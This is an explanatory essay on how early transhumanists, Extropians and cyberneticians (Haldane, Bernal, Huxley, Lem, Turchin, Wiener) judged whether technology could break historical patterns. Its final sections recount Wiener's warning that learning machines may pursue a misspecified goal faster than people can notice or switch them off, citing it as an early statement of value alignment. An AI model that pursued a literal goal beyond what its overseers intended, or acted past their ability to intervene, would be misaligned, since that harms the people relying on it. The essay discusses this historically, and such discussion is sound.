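# Early transhumanist and cybernetic views on whether the future could break with historical patterns

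## The writers and the question

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Its early advocates wrote between the 1920s and the early 2000s. Midway through that period, other scientists founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. People ordinarily judge what will happen by what has happened before, predicting next year's harvest from past harvests or a grandchild's life from a grandparent's. Writers in both traditions faced the question of whether this still works once people can use technology to remake the human body or build a machine that thinks.

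The Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation at the centre of transhumanism in the 1990s, wrote in the prologue to its principles that old philosophies of life contain much wisdom but have "little or nothing to say" about technologies that let people change their own identity. This criticism was about guidance for living, but most of the dispute was about prediction, and people who spoke of a break with the past could mean quite different things by it.

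### What would count as a break

A *change of rate* means that growth or invention becomes much faster or slower than past trends imply. For example, a child who has grown five or six centimetres a year for several years might grow nine the next year.

A *change of driver* means that something other than natural selection or unaided human minds starts to determine what happens next. In a house, for example, a thermostat replaces the person who used to get up and turn the heating down, though the room may stay at the same temperature as before.

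*Loss of foresight* means that knowledge of the past stops helping people predict the future. For example, a shopkeeper can use twenty years of sales ledgers to decide how much to order for Christmas, but the ledgers stop being useful if the town's only factory closes.

A person can accept one of these and reject the others. The growth spurt is a sharp change of rate that parents can predict, and the thermostat takes over the heating without changing the room's temperature. Similarly, someone might think that parents will one day choose their children's genes, and so push natural selection aside, yet expect the effects to arrive over centuries and roughly as planned. Someone else might expect the pace of invention to double while humans go on doing the inventing. A pessimist about forecasting need not expect acceleration or clever machines, because one unexpected discovery is enough to make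 a forecast wrong.

Transhumanists did divide along these lines. In February and March 2002, subscribers to the Extropians' email list answered a poll about the next breakthrough or shake-up that would radically reshape humanity's future. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, reports that 21% expected "no such event, just equal acceleration across all areas". The poll did not define what sort of event would count, so the figure is only a rough sign of opinion. Still, it fits what the Extropians' founder, More (2013), wrote in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. He said transhumanists agree that radical change is possible and desirable, but beyond that "consensus immediately dissolves" over its rate, shape and risks.

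### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Any claim about a change in growth rate needs a baseline, and the usual one is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate and so doubles in a fixed time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years reaches 2 after 10 years, 4 after 20 and 1,024 after a century, growing by about 7.2% every year.

*A history of transhumanist thought* (Bostrom, 2005) gives two real examples of exponential growth. Moore's law is the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. The world economy has doubled about every fifteen years in modern times, and if it kept doing so for a century, it would grow about a hundredfold. The future could therefore look very different from the present even if the rate of growth stayed the same.

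Hyperbolic growth works differently. Here the percentage rate itself rises with size, so the doubling times shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5, the next 2.5, each half as long as the one before. Add up the waits: 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on creeps ever closer to 20 and never passes it. An endless series of doublings fits inside twenty years. A short formula produces the same numbers:

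size = 20 / (20 − t), where t is the number of years since the start.

The growth rate at any moment is the size divided by 20, so it is 5% a year at the start, 10% after one doubling and 20% after two. At year 20 the formula divides by zero.

| Year | Doubles every 10 years | Doubling time halves at each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
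| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.98 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 4 | no value |

For the first ten years the hyperbolic quantity is, if anything, slightly smaller than the exponential one. Someone with rough data covering a single doubling could not tell which curve the world was following, although by year 20 the exponential quantity has reached only 4 and the hyperbolic one has grown without limit.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so before year 20 either some shortage must slow the growth or some process that the formula leaves out must take over. Mathematicians call a point where a formula breaks down a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word for a transition that greater-than-human intelligence would bring about. The shared word makes it easy to confuse a formula's failure with a limit on what anyone can know about the future. The formula has no value for year 20 and gives a meaningless negative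 size for year 21, but people may still be able to know something about year 21. Even the explosion in year 19 breaks with the trend only for someone who had read the early figures as exponential, since a hyperbolic trend predicts it.

### From British scientists to the Extropians

The earliest of these writers were British scientists. In the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal published speculative essays about people taking charge of their own biology. In 1957, the biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" for a related hope.

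The cyberneticians came to the question from mathematics and engineering. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named the field in the 1940s, put feedback at its centre. Feedback is a loop in which a system's output affects its next input. Negative feedback steadies a system. A thermostat, for example, turns the heat off when a room gets warm and back on when it cools. Positive feedback amplifies change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a faint hum grows into a howl. A society contains both kinds of loop, so the idea of feedback cannot settle whether history can break with its past patterns without some account of which loops are stronger.

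The Extropians were a transhumanist circle of the 1990s. Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student who had moved from Oxford to the University of Southern California, changed his name to Max More to signal that he meant always to improve. He and a fellow graduate student, Tom W. Bell, who also wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*. Bell coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The first issue came out in August or September 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). The two editors made 50 photocopies and gave them to anyone who would take them, More (2001) recalled in the email *Re: Re-crafting the extropian image*. By 1997, when the magazine moved to the web, it had several thousand subscribers.

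The email list followed in 1991. Bostrom and Hughes both date the Extropy Institute to 1992. A copy of More's principles on the Lifeboat Foundation's website supports this, as it is dated 7 August 1992 and signed by More as the institute's executive director. But in a later history, More wrote that the institute set up the list in 1991, so some version of the institute may have existed a little earlier. Conferences ran roughly every two years from 1994 to 2001. According to More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first, and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky gave it at the second. The institute has since shut down, as Reason reported in *Extropy Institute Closes*.

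It is hard to say who belonged, since people could give a keynote speech or post a few times without committing to a creed. Bostrom, a philosopher who was around at the time, remembers the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and the computer scientist Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko as among the list's more thoughtful regulars. He adds that the list also attracted people who liked the ideas but were not inclined to join a group. Other participants included a young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a self-improving artificial intelligence, Nick Szabo, who wrote on digital contracts, and Eric Drexler, known for his work on molecular machines. The rank and file were less varied than these names suggest. In the 2002 poll, more than 80% were male, more than half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarian or something close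 to anarchist.

### More's Extropian Principles

*The Extropian Principles*, the nearest thing the circle had to a creed, went through many versions. Version 2.6 (More, 1996) lists five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order.

Boundless Expansion is the principle of progress. It calls for "Perpetually overcoming constraints on our progress and possibilities", and More supports it with a brief history of life. In his account, mindless matter gave rise to organisms, organisms developed brains, and with human awareness "the rate of advancement sharply accelerated". Extropians want to "sustain and quicken" that process. The past is still a guide in this account because the rate of progress and what drives it have both changed before, which sets a precedent for further changes. The argument is attractive but fairly thin,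 because a handful of accelerations is a small sample and More's history follows only the branch of life that led to humans like him.

Dynamic Optimism calls for "a rational, action-based optimism, shunning both blind faith and stagnant pessimism". By faith, More meant confidence that God or the state will deliver a better future. He thought it made people passive, when progress depends on effort. But he based his optimism on trends, writing that scientific learning was accelerating and living standards were rising, and so "we project continuing progress". In the same passage, he wrote that this acceleration leads, "in the eyes of some of us", to a Singularity, a time so different and so fast-moving that nobody can accurately foresee life beyond it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had argued for that idea in 1993.

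So every Extropian was supposed to accept acceleration, but not necessarily that it would lead to a point beyond which no one could foresee events. The two beliefs are in tension, because a trend that ends at such a point gives no reason to expect good things after it. An Extropian who believed in the Singularity therefore needed some other reason for optimism about what followed.

Spontaneous Order means "Supporting decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes", above all free markets. Hughes traces the reasoning to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. The argument is that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, so no group of experts can understand a whole economy well enough to run it, and a society that wants to keep progressing should leave people free to experiment. This too is a limit on foresight, but it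 already applies to planners and doesn't depend on future technology. More combined this view with great confidence about the general direction the future would take. Goertzel, who knew several Extropians, was less sure. He granted that one could plausibly argue that unregulated technology would eventually benefit poorer people too, but he thought the argument was wrong. He also noticed how little attention Extropian writers gave to the matter, and wondered how seriously they took it.

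In October 1998 More finished a new version, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More 1998). It has seven principles, with Perpetual Progress, Practical Optimism and Open Society replacing the three above. More (2000) explained in the email *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* that "Boundless Expansion" had struck many readers as growth for its own sake, and that he wanted to stress improvement. Open Society left room for institutions other than markets. In the passage on optimism, More still describes technological and social development as continuing to accelerate, but he removed the clause about a Singularity.

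### What survives

The British scientists and the cyberneticians left mainly books and papers. These show what an author was willing to defend in public, at length and after revision, but they are poor evidence of how many people shared those views.

There is much more material on the Extropians. Their magazine ran to 17 issues, and a volunteer who posts as Deku-shrub has pieced together most of them. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* lists the contents, so readers can see when a topic reached print. Issue 13, for instance, carried Hanson's article on what would happen if uploads (human minds copied into computers) came before other advances.

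Emails are another source. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a search tool that at first covered 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over some eight years. Its maker later added the list's successor, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. Emails show the day an idea was posted, and often the objections that followed within hours. But an email may record only a passing mood, and a prolific poster can look like a majority. The archive probably has few messages from the early years. When More posted his principles in July 1996, the list was already five years old, and he mentioned that it had just moved to a new server and that messages were now appearing in the archive.

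Participants' memories fill some of the gaps, though they can be unreliable. In a comment on Roots of Progress, More credits Finney and several other Extropians with creating Bitcoin, which is hard to check because Bitcoin's inventor used a pseudonym. The magazine supports a more modest claim, that Finney was writing there about electronic cash by issue 10, in 1993.

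## Taking over evolution

Natural selection has no aims. Animals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and over many generations the species changes. The argument that humans could take over evolution adds the premise that evolution has now produced a creature able to understand the process. Once that creature can alter its own heredity or rebuild its own body, it begins to choose what its descendants are like. Its choices would then drive evolution and could also speed it up, since a breeder or a surgeon can work much faster than selection in the wild.

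### Choosing the next generation

Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, counted six "biological inventions" in the human past, by which he meant new relationships between people and other living things, or between one person and another. Four were prehistoric: taming animals, growing crops, using fungi to make alcohol, and a shift in what men found attractive in women, which he thought had redirected sexual selection. The two recent ones were killing bacteria and controlling conception. Haldane thought such inventions nearly always looked indecent at first and came to seem natural later. His example was milking, which he suggested people would find odd if they imagined drinking some other fluid from a cow.

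Haldane suggested that the next invention would be ectogenesis, growing babies outside the body. He described it through a made-up essay by a Cambridge student 150 years in the future. In the student's account, two scientists produce the first such child in 1951, France is producing 60,000 a year by 1968, and eventually fewer than 30% of British children are "born of woman". Only a small, selected group of men and women become ancestors of the next generation, so each generation improves on the last, with more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. Haldane himself argued that politicians have to find institutions to fit national character, which changes slowly and by unknown laws, but that selective breeding might let people "change character as quickly as institutions". He imagined election posters that promised more musicians, or a prehensile tail for the voters' great-grandchildren.

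Haldane ended by declaring that "the thing that has not been is the thing that shall be", which reverses a verse of Ecclesiastes. Taken literally, this would make the past useless as a guide, but he based his case for ectogenesis on experiments biologists had already done, such as growing rabbit embryos in serum for some days. He also noted that a chemist of the late seventeenth century would have been right to expect science to have uses, though laughably wrong about what they would be. So he relied on the history of science to predict its future power, even though he distrusted old customs as a guide to new ones. That was roughly how things turned out. The first baby conceived outside the body was born in 1978, but a woman carried her through pregnancy, and Haldane's dates for ectogenesis passed without anyone being born that way.

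The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied within the year in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), disputing the politics but not the biology. He wrote that scientists imagine people like themselves will run the reforms they propose, when average officials will. These officials would breed the types they admire, so prime ministers and bishops might father half the next generation. A government with the power to sterilise people would come to treat opposition as proof of imbecility, and would gradually extend sterilisation to epileptics, alcoholics and others. Rulers might also use injections to make their own children commanding and workers' children obedient.

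Russell could accept that natural selection might lose its hold and still expect rulers to use the new power as they had used older ones, so political history would still be a guide to the future. There was good evidence for this view in the next two decades. Under a German law of 1933, doctors sterilised roughly 400,000 people, on grounds that included epilepsy and alcoholism. Russell did not oppose eugenics in principle, and called reducing imbecility "a most desirable object". Haldane had mocked the idea of a eugenic official who assigns marriage partners. But someone still has to choose the ancestors in his story, and the fictional student mentions national standards of selection without explaining who sets them.

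Thomas (2024) makes the same complaint about present-day transhumanists. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* argues that they treat technology as a tool that reason can use for any purpose, and neglect the capitalist economy that shapes it.

### Bernal's method

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the physicist J. D. Bernal (1929) began by asking how anyone could study the future, and warned against two errors. People mistake what they want for what will happen, especially in the near future. They also mistake accidental features of their own society for laws of nature, which distorts their view of the distant future.

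To avoid both, Bernal borrowed a principle from the geologist Charles Lyell, who had explained ancient rocks by processes still at work. He reasoned that the present state of the world and the forces acting in it already contain the future state. History shows how things have changed and so how they may go on changing, but until someone discovers laws of history, a forecaster must use it mainly "as a storehouse of illustrative facts". The physical sciences provide firmer knowledge. Human desires matter too, because they increasingly cause change, though people rarely get the change they wanted.

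His procedure was roughly to follow the tendencies already visible for the near future and, for the period after that, to work out what people could do with present knowledge and further knowledge of the same kind. He took one field at a time, pretending that the others stood still. He then combined the results and checked that they fit together, since chemical control of life, for example, would need very advanced chemical apparatus.

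Bernal saw two weaknesses in this kind of forecasting. A forecaster has to leave out discoveries that nobody has imagined, and one of these might change the course of history. Even within a single field, a forecaster can predict the direction of development but not its speed. Because the fields affect one another, uncertainty about their speeds makes the combined forecast less reliable the further ahead it reaches.

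In a 1968 foreword, Bernal noted that space travel by rocket had come true and that energy supplies had grown far beyond his predictions. He also listed discoveries and inventions made since he wrote the book, including nuclear fission, the laser, the electronic computer and the double helix of DNA. He thought the last two chapters, which combined the separate fields, most needed alteration, and by his own reasoning they were also the most likely to go wrong.

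### New bodies and a divided species

Bernal thought selective breeding was too slow and too limited by "the possibilities of flesh and blood". He wrote that the material of heredity was hard to reach. The discovery of the double helix began to make it accessible 24 years later. Bernal preferred surgery, which he presented as the next step in a long series of additions to the body. An ape-ancestor who picked up a stone had in effect added to its body, and clothes and spectacles were more lasting additions. Putting such additions inside living tissue would be the decisive step.

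Bernal described the result in what he called a fable. It begins with 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, devoted to dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons then move the person's brain into a short, rigid cylinder, where a machine supplies it with blood. They connect its nerves to telescopes, microphones, chemical sensors and mechanical hands, some of them far away. Bernal argued that this would be more efficient, because the limbs of someone who lives mainly by thinking are parasites that use nine-tenths of the energy in food.

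He expected a "much more fundamental break" to follow. If a surgeon can connect a nerve to an electrical device, the device can also connect that nerve to someone else's brain. People might start by exchanging thoughts and end with permanent links, forming a compound mind. As older members died, new ones would join and the shared memories would survive, so the mind could live indefinitely, barring accidents.

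Bernal could not foresee how these beings would think. He wrote that minds had always evolved together with bodies, so surgeons would alter the body before anyone knew the mental effects. Those effects might wreck the whole organism or greatly improve it. He also could not tell whether compound minds would merge into one intelligence or remain separate and come into conflict. He thought he could foresee what people would build more easily than what they would want afterwards.

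Bernal nevertheless denied that the new bodies would be a real departure from evolution. Natural selection gives old parts new uses, and his example was a fish's swim bladder turning into a lung. (Biologists now think that lungs came first, but his point still holds.) In his view, surgeons would continue this pattern in place of natural selection by giving old nerves new uses, with a wider choice of methods.

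Not everyone would take part in the bodily changes Bernal predicted, and he admitted some distaste for them himself. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper notice of his book, called it "briskly dogmatic and provocative". Bernal thought public hostility might even stop the changes. He expected them to come more and more often, and people to react more violently as they sped up. But each change would also give more power to the people making it. The outcome depended on whether the hostility or the power grew faster, and he wrote that the mechanisers had always won so far.

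A third possibility was that humanity would split. Bernal gave his whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance", without saying how he reached the figure. He knew that history seemed to count against a permanent division. Aristocracies had often looked as if they would stay above everyone else for good, but then they fell or the rest caught up. He attributed this to aristocrats differing only superficially from other people and not continuing to advance. Scientists with altered bodies would differ more deeply and keep advancing. Together with those who thought like them, they would make up perhaps a tenth of the world's population. They might move into space and leave the earth as "a human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know they were being watched, or they might reduce the number of ordinary humans by force.

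Bernal also gave reasons to doubt a split. Science depended on workers and recruits from the whole population, and scientists felt as attached to the rest of humanity as anyone did. He expected both obstacles to weaken with time. Surgeons have since taken the first steps in his programme by connecting devices to human nerves, but mostly to restore hearing or movement, and the patients have so far not formed a separate class. This is only modest evidence against him, because the split he described required alterations that gave people large advantages over everyone else.

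### Influence without control

Julian Huxley's version was much gentler. Huxley (1957, reprinted 2015), in *Transhumanism*, began by claiming that after a thousand million years of evolution "the universe is becoming conscious of itself". He meant that a few human beings had come to understand the universe's history and something of its possible future. He compared man's position to being suddenly made "managing director" of "the business of evolution", without being asked and without being able to refuse. The work sounds almost ordinary: better education, more beautiful towns, limits on population growth, and training in spiritual experience. Huxley wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Even so, he thought that enough believers in transhumanism could bring humanity to the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human who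 lived several hundred thousand years ago.

Huxley's image of man as the managing director of evolution treats knowledge, influence and control as one thing. People understand evolution, and they certainly influence it, though often by accident. When doctors prescribe antibiotics, for example, the drugs kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so the doctors change bacterial evolution without meaning to. Huxley wrote that man determines the direction of evolution whether or not he is conscious of doing so. People can influence evolution unknowingly, but a managing director who does not know what the firm is doing is hardly managing it. To control evolution, people would also have to foresee the effects of their actions and agree on what they wanted.

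The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem doubted that anyone was in charge of technological evolution. His *Summa Technologiae* (1964), which draws heavily on cybernetics, compared it with biological evolution. In both, a new type starts out small, clumsy and similar to what came before. The first birds resembled feathered lizards and could barely fly, and the first car looked like a coach without its horses. A successful type spreads into many specialised forms, as the car gave rise to buses, tanks and fire engines. When a rival threatens it, it may grow enormous before it dies out. Lem's examples were the last zeppelins and steam locomotives, which he likened to the giant dinosaurs. Some small relative may survive where competition is weak.

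No one planned this sequence. Lem wrote that the people who took up farming were not following the idea of some Stone Age Einstein. The change took many generations, and each found the methods it inherited as natural as the sunrise. Lem asked whether people cause technology or technology causes people, and suspected that the answer might change over time. His view differs from Huxley's because it allows natural selection to lose its influence on humanity without human purposes replacing it as the driver of change.

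Lem did see a large difference in freedom between kinds of system, which he ranked by adapting a classification by the French writer Pierre de Latil. The lowest are tools such as hammers, which do one thing. Next come machines that regulate themselves by feedback, then animals and humans, which can reprogram their own behaviour. A species has more freedom still, since it can reorganise its own structure over time. Technology as a whole can also use any material in the universe, and may even create materials that do not occur naturally. This wider range of materials supports Bernal's contrast between what evolution can do with flesh and what engineers can do with everything else. It also makes technology's course harder to predict, because more paths are open to it.

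Lem had little faith in forecasts. He wrote that people extend new inventions into the future in straight lines, which is why nineteenth-century artists drew skies full of balloons. They also expect history to have endings, like a novel. If a thinker in the 1930s had been told that two hostile camps would be able to destroy each other by 1960, they would have predicted annihilation or disarmament. When Lem was writing, more than fifteen years had passed without either.

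### A limit on what brains can absorb

He also thought science might slow down. As Afflictor's *Our Society Will Approach An 'Information Barrier'* summarises the argument, scientific advances protect a civilisation and so make further advances possible, but this positive feedback loop also produces more and more information. Human brains evolved for other purposes, and at some point they can no longer interpret and use it all. Exponential growth in science then ends, and without some major intervention civilisation falls into a crisis from which it may never fully recover. Most transhumanists had in mind a change of rate in the opposite direction.

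Arithmetic supports part of this. If one person in a thousand is a scientist and the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years while the population stays the same, everyone would have to be a scientist after ten doublings, or 150 years. The number of scientists therefore can't keep growing at that rate, whatever anyone discovers.

This does not mean that understanding must stop too, or that civilisation must collapse. Bernal had considered a similar danger, that nature might prove too complicated for the supply of capable minds to keep up. He guessed that this would not happen, because good theories and notation make difficult things easier. An astronomer who knows Newton's laws, for example, does not need to memorise long tables of planetary positions. The barrier is a serious threat only if facts pile up faster than people can find short descriptions of them, and neither writer could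 show whether they would.

Lem's own solution was "information farming", an artificial process that would grow scientific theories much as evolution grows organisms, by producing many variants and keeping those that fit the facts. People would then escape a slowdown by accepting another change in what drives development, with something other than human minds making the discoveries.

### Turchin's staircase

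Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, made the most systematic version of the argument. His book *The Phenomenon of Science* appeared in English in 1977, the year he emigrated to the United States. Turchin described evolution as a series of *metasystem transitions*, in which similar systems join into a larger one and a new mechanism begins to control them. As a rough analogy, twenty musicians who each keep their own time form a system with a new level of control once they start following a conductor.

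Turchin traced six such transitions, from the first moving cells to human society. At each step, the newest activity from the previous step comes under control.

| New ability | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Position | A cell swims by beating its flagella |
| Irritability | Movement | A touch makes a simple animal contract |
| Complex reflex | Irritability | A frog's nerves combine many signals before it snaps at a fly |
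| Association | Reflexes | A dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell |
| Human thinking | Association | A person imagines a tool that does not yet exist |
| Culture | Thinking | A shared language and science shape what people think |

The step from association to thinking is the most important for the argument. An animal connects two things, such as a bell and food, because it has encountered them together. Humans can connect things at will, so they can make plans about objects they have never seen. Turchin thought this let people create new levels of control on purpose. One of his main examples was mathematics, in which people first count sheep, then do arithmetic with the numbers, and then use algebra to study the rules of arithmetic.

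He compared the effect to a child at the foot of a giant staircase. For years the child is too short to climb the first step, but once tall enough, the child can climb the rest too, because the steps are equally high. Someone who knew this could predict a rapid ascent after the first step, even though the long wait might suggest that the child would never climb at all.

If Turchin was right, sudden leaps to a new kind of system are the historical pattern. Between leaps, the existing kind of system multiplies and becomes more varied. To expect the next leap, a forecaster has to look at the whole series and not only at the growth since the last one. A being above humanity would therefore break every trend of the human period but continue the older pattern of leaps.

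In *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn proposed what the next transition might be. They expected people to physically join their nervous systems and form "super-beings", and hoped this would lead to a kind of immortality. The idea closely resembles Bernal's compound mind of sixty years earlier, but Turchin and Joslyn had a general theory that seemed to require it.

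### Whether past leaps predict another

Turchin's series has the same weakness as More's brief history of life, since both follow only the branch that led to humans. A chief executive may have had six promotions in a row, but that is little evidence of a new clerk's chance of getting even one, and it does not show that the executive will get a seventh. Most living things never advanced through Turchin's series. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without a nervous system, and jellyfish for over half a billion without a brain. A fair estimate of how often one leap follows another would have to include the lineages that stopped.

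Different writers also chose different leaps. Haldane's six inventions included beer and birth control, neither of which is on Turchin's list. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry picked events such as the origin of chromosomes, sex and multicellular animals. Their list overlaps with Turchin's mainly at the end, with human language and society. Turchin at least had a rule for deciding what counted, but almost any organised thing contains parts that control other parts, so the rule leaves a lot of room for judgement.

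Whether a change counts as sudden depends on the time scale. The adoption of farming looks like a leap on a chart of human history, but by Lem's account the people who lived through it hardly noticed any change. Several of Turchin's steps may have taken many millions of years, so his theory allows the next one to take a century or a million years. The metasystem transition itself provides no numbers for estimating the pace. Robin Hanson later looked for them in past eras of economic growth, and Hans Moravec looked for them in the falling cost of computing.

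The prediction about the child on the staircase works because the steps are equally high and the child's legs are long enough, and the number of steps already climbed adds nothing to it. To predict another leap in evolution, a forecaster likewise has to show that people have gained a particular ability and that it will get them past the next obstacle. Haldane came closest to doing this. His best forecast, that doctors would one day fertilise human eggs outside the body, rested on what biologists could already do with rabbits.

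## Norbert Wiener on progress and control

Turchin saw a long series of advances leading up to human technology, whereas Norbert Wiener thought rapid progress was recent, unusual and quite possibly temporary. He argued this in "Progress and Entropy", a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). By 1960 he was more worried about machines that learn, fearing that people would give one a badly described task and notice the mistake too late to stop the machine.

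### Islands of order

According to the second law of thermodynamics, entropy, or disorder, tends to rise in any isolated system, one that nothing enters or leaves. A cup of hot coffee in a sealed room cools until it and the room are the same temperature, and it never heats up again by itself. Wiener thought the whole universe would very probably end this way, in a state where "nothing really new ever happens".

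Progress is still possible in the meantime, because people are not isolated systems. Wiener explained this with a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A demon guards the doors of a box of gas, letting fast molecules out through one door and slow ones through another. One side grows hot and the other cold, and the difference could run an engine. The demon creates order by sorting the molecules, but it needs light to see which are fast. In a closed box, the light soon settles into equilibrium with the gas and the demon can no longer see. It can keep working only if fresh light arrives from a hotter source outside.

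The earth receives energy from the sun, so plants, people and some machines can build up order for a while. Wiener called them "local and temporary islands of decreasing entropy". They build this order partly through feedback. In a simple reflex, feedback corrects a single movement. In more advanced kinds of feedback, an animal or machine uses experience to change its whole way of behaving, which Wiener counted as learning.

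This physics makes progress possible but doesn't guarantee it. It also gives no useful date for when progress must end, since the sun will shine for billions of years. Wiener had to turn to history to argue that progress might stop much sooner.

### Four hundred unusual years

Wiener argued that people's working lives changed very little for most of history. A sailor from the ship that carried Saint Paul to Malta would have been fairly at home on a sailing ship of Joseph Conrad's time, nearly two thousand years later. A Babylonian temple administrator could have kept the books of an early plantation in the American South. Even the smoothbore musket was less accurate and slower to fire than the longbow. Repeated, revolutionary change began only with the Renaissance and the great voyages, and reached its modern pace well into the nineteenth century.

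Wiener concluded that earlier history contains no parallel to the steam engine, the telegraph and the atomic bomb. Some economists replied that the recent changes differed from earlier ones only in degree. Wiener answered that a medicinal dose of strychnine also differs from a fatal one only in degree.

Wiener thought the break with the past had already happened. The rate of change had risen so far that ancient history was a poor guide to modern life. But he did not think people could safely extend the modern trend either, because it had depended on Europeans finding thinly settled continents full of resources. He compared them to the guests at the Mad Hatter's tea party, who move to the next seat when they finish the tea and cakes at their own, and who avoid Alice's question about what happens when they get back to the beginning.

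Wiener also distinguished the belief that invention will continue indefinitely from the belief that this is good. Many Americans held both, and More later combined them in his principle of Boundless Expansion. Wiener doubted both, though he thought civilisation might last a long time if people recognised the new needs they had created. "We have modified our environment so radically that we must now modify ourselves", he wrote. Wiener was not a transhumanist, although this line resembles a transhumanist slogan. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he recalled a dinner at which doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, discussed abolishing death from old age, an idea he found "very terrifying". He thought that humanity could not long survive if everyone lived indefinitely, and that doctors would have to decide whose lives to end.

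Events since 1950 only partly support Wiener's argument. The world's population has more than tripled and its economic output has grown more than tenfold, largely because people found better ways to grow food and extract materials. Usable resources proved larger than they had seemed. But burning fossil fuels has warmed the climate, which is the kind of delayed harm he had in mind. His argument gives good reason to doubt that growth must continue, but it can't be used to predict when growth will stop.

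### The second industrial revolution

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued human muscle by making it compete with machines. He expected a second one to devalue the brain in the same way, at least for simpler and more routine decisions. People whose only skill was routine work would then have little work to sell.

Wiener expected this to happen quickly and painfully. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted that businesses would buy the new tools for immediate profit, "irrespective of what long-time damage they can do". In a 1949 draft for the New York Times, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he warned of an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" and of factories with almost no employees. In a news report reposted by Afflictor, he roughly estimated that the new tools would take 10 or 20 years to come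 into their own, or less if there was a war with Russia.

The factories took much longer. Manufacturing employment in the United States kept growing, with interruptions, until 1979. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had worked at IBM, commented on one of Wiener's papers and blamed the difficulty of connecting computers to the physical world (Samuel, 1981). He pointed out that people in the early 1950s had not appreciated that even the most menial factory job depends on vision.

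Wiener made the opposite mistake about office work. In the paper Samuel was discussing, Wiener denied that machines would soon turn speech into writing, translate languages or replace file clerks without human help. By 1981, storing and processing information had become the computer's main use, and machines now do all of those jobs. Bernal had warned that a forecaster can predict the direction of development but not its speed. Wiener got the general direction right but was wrong about both the speed and the order.

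### A program that beat its programmer

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its maker has not put into it, and that the maker will therefore always be in control. His main evidence was a program that Samuel had written at IBM to play checkers (draughts).

A simple program of this kind gives every legal move a score. It measures features of the resulting position, such as how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces are left. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it.

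Samuel's program could also analyse past games and change the weights to favour the kinds of position that had led to wins. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gave 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as examples of possible weights. The following made-up moves show how much difference such a small change can make.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Command of squares | 2 | 1 |
| Mobility | 0 | 1 |
| Pieces | 0 | 2 |
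| Score with weights 10:3:2 | 20 | 17 |
| Score with weights 9:4:4 | 18 | 21 |

The program plays A with the first set of weights and B with the second. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights but never chose B. According to Wiener, checkers programs could be clearly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

Wiener granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but he thought they might understand it too late. If a car is going too fast, it hits a wall before the driver has time to see the wall and brake. Similarly, an engineer might work out why a machine made a disastrous decision months after the machine had carried it out.

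An off switch does not solve this problem, because the machine's operator may have no way of knowing when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody wants, before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

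### The monkey's paw

Wiener's best illustration came from a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. An elderly couple acquire a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that their son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. They wish for their son back, but when something knocks at the door in the night, they use the last wish to send it away.

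The couple got exactly what they asked for. They took it for granted that their son should not die for the money, so they did not mention it. They also had no chance to cancel the wish when they saw how the paw would grant it. Either a more complete wish or a chance to cancel would have saved him.

This is why Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes him as an early statement of the value alignment problem, alongside a similar warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

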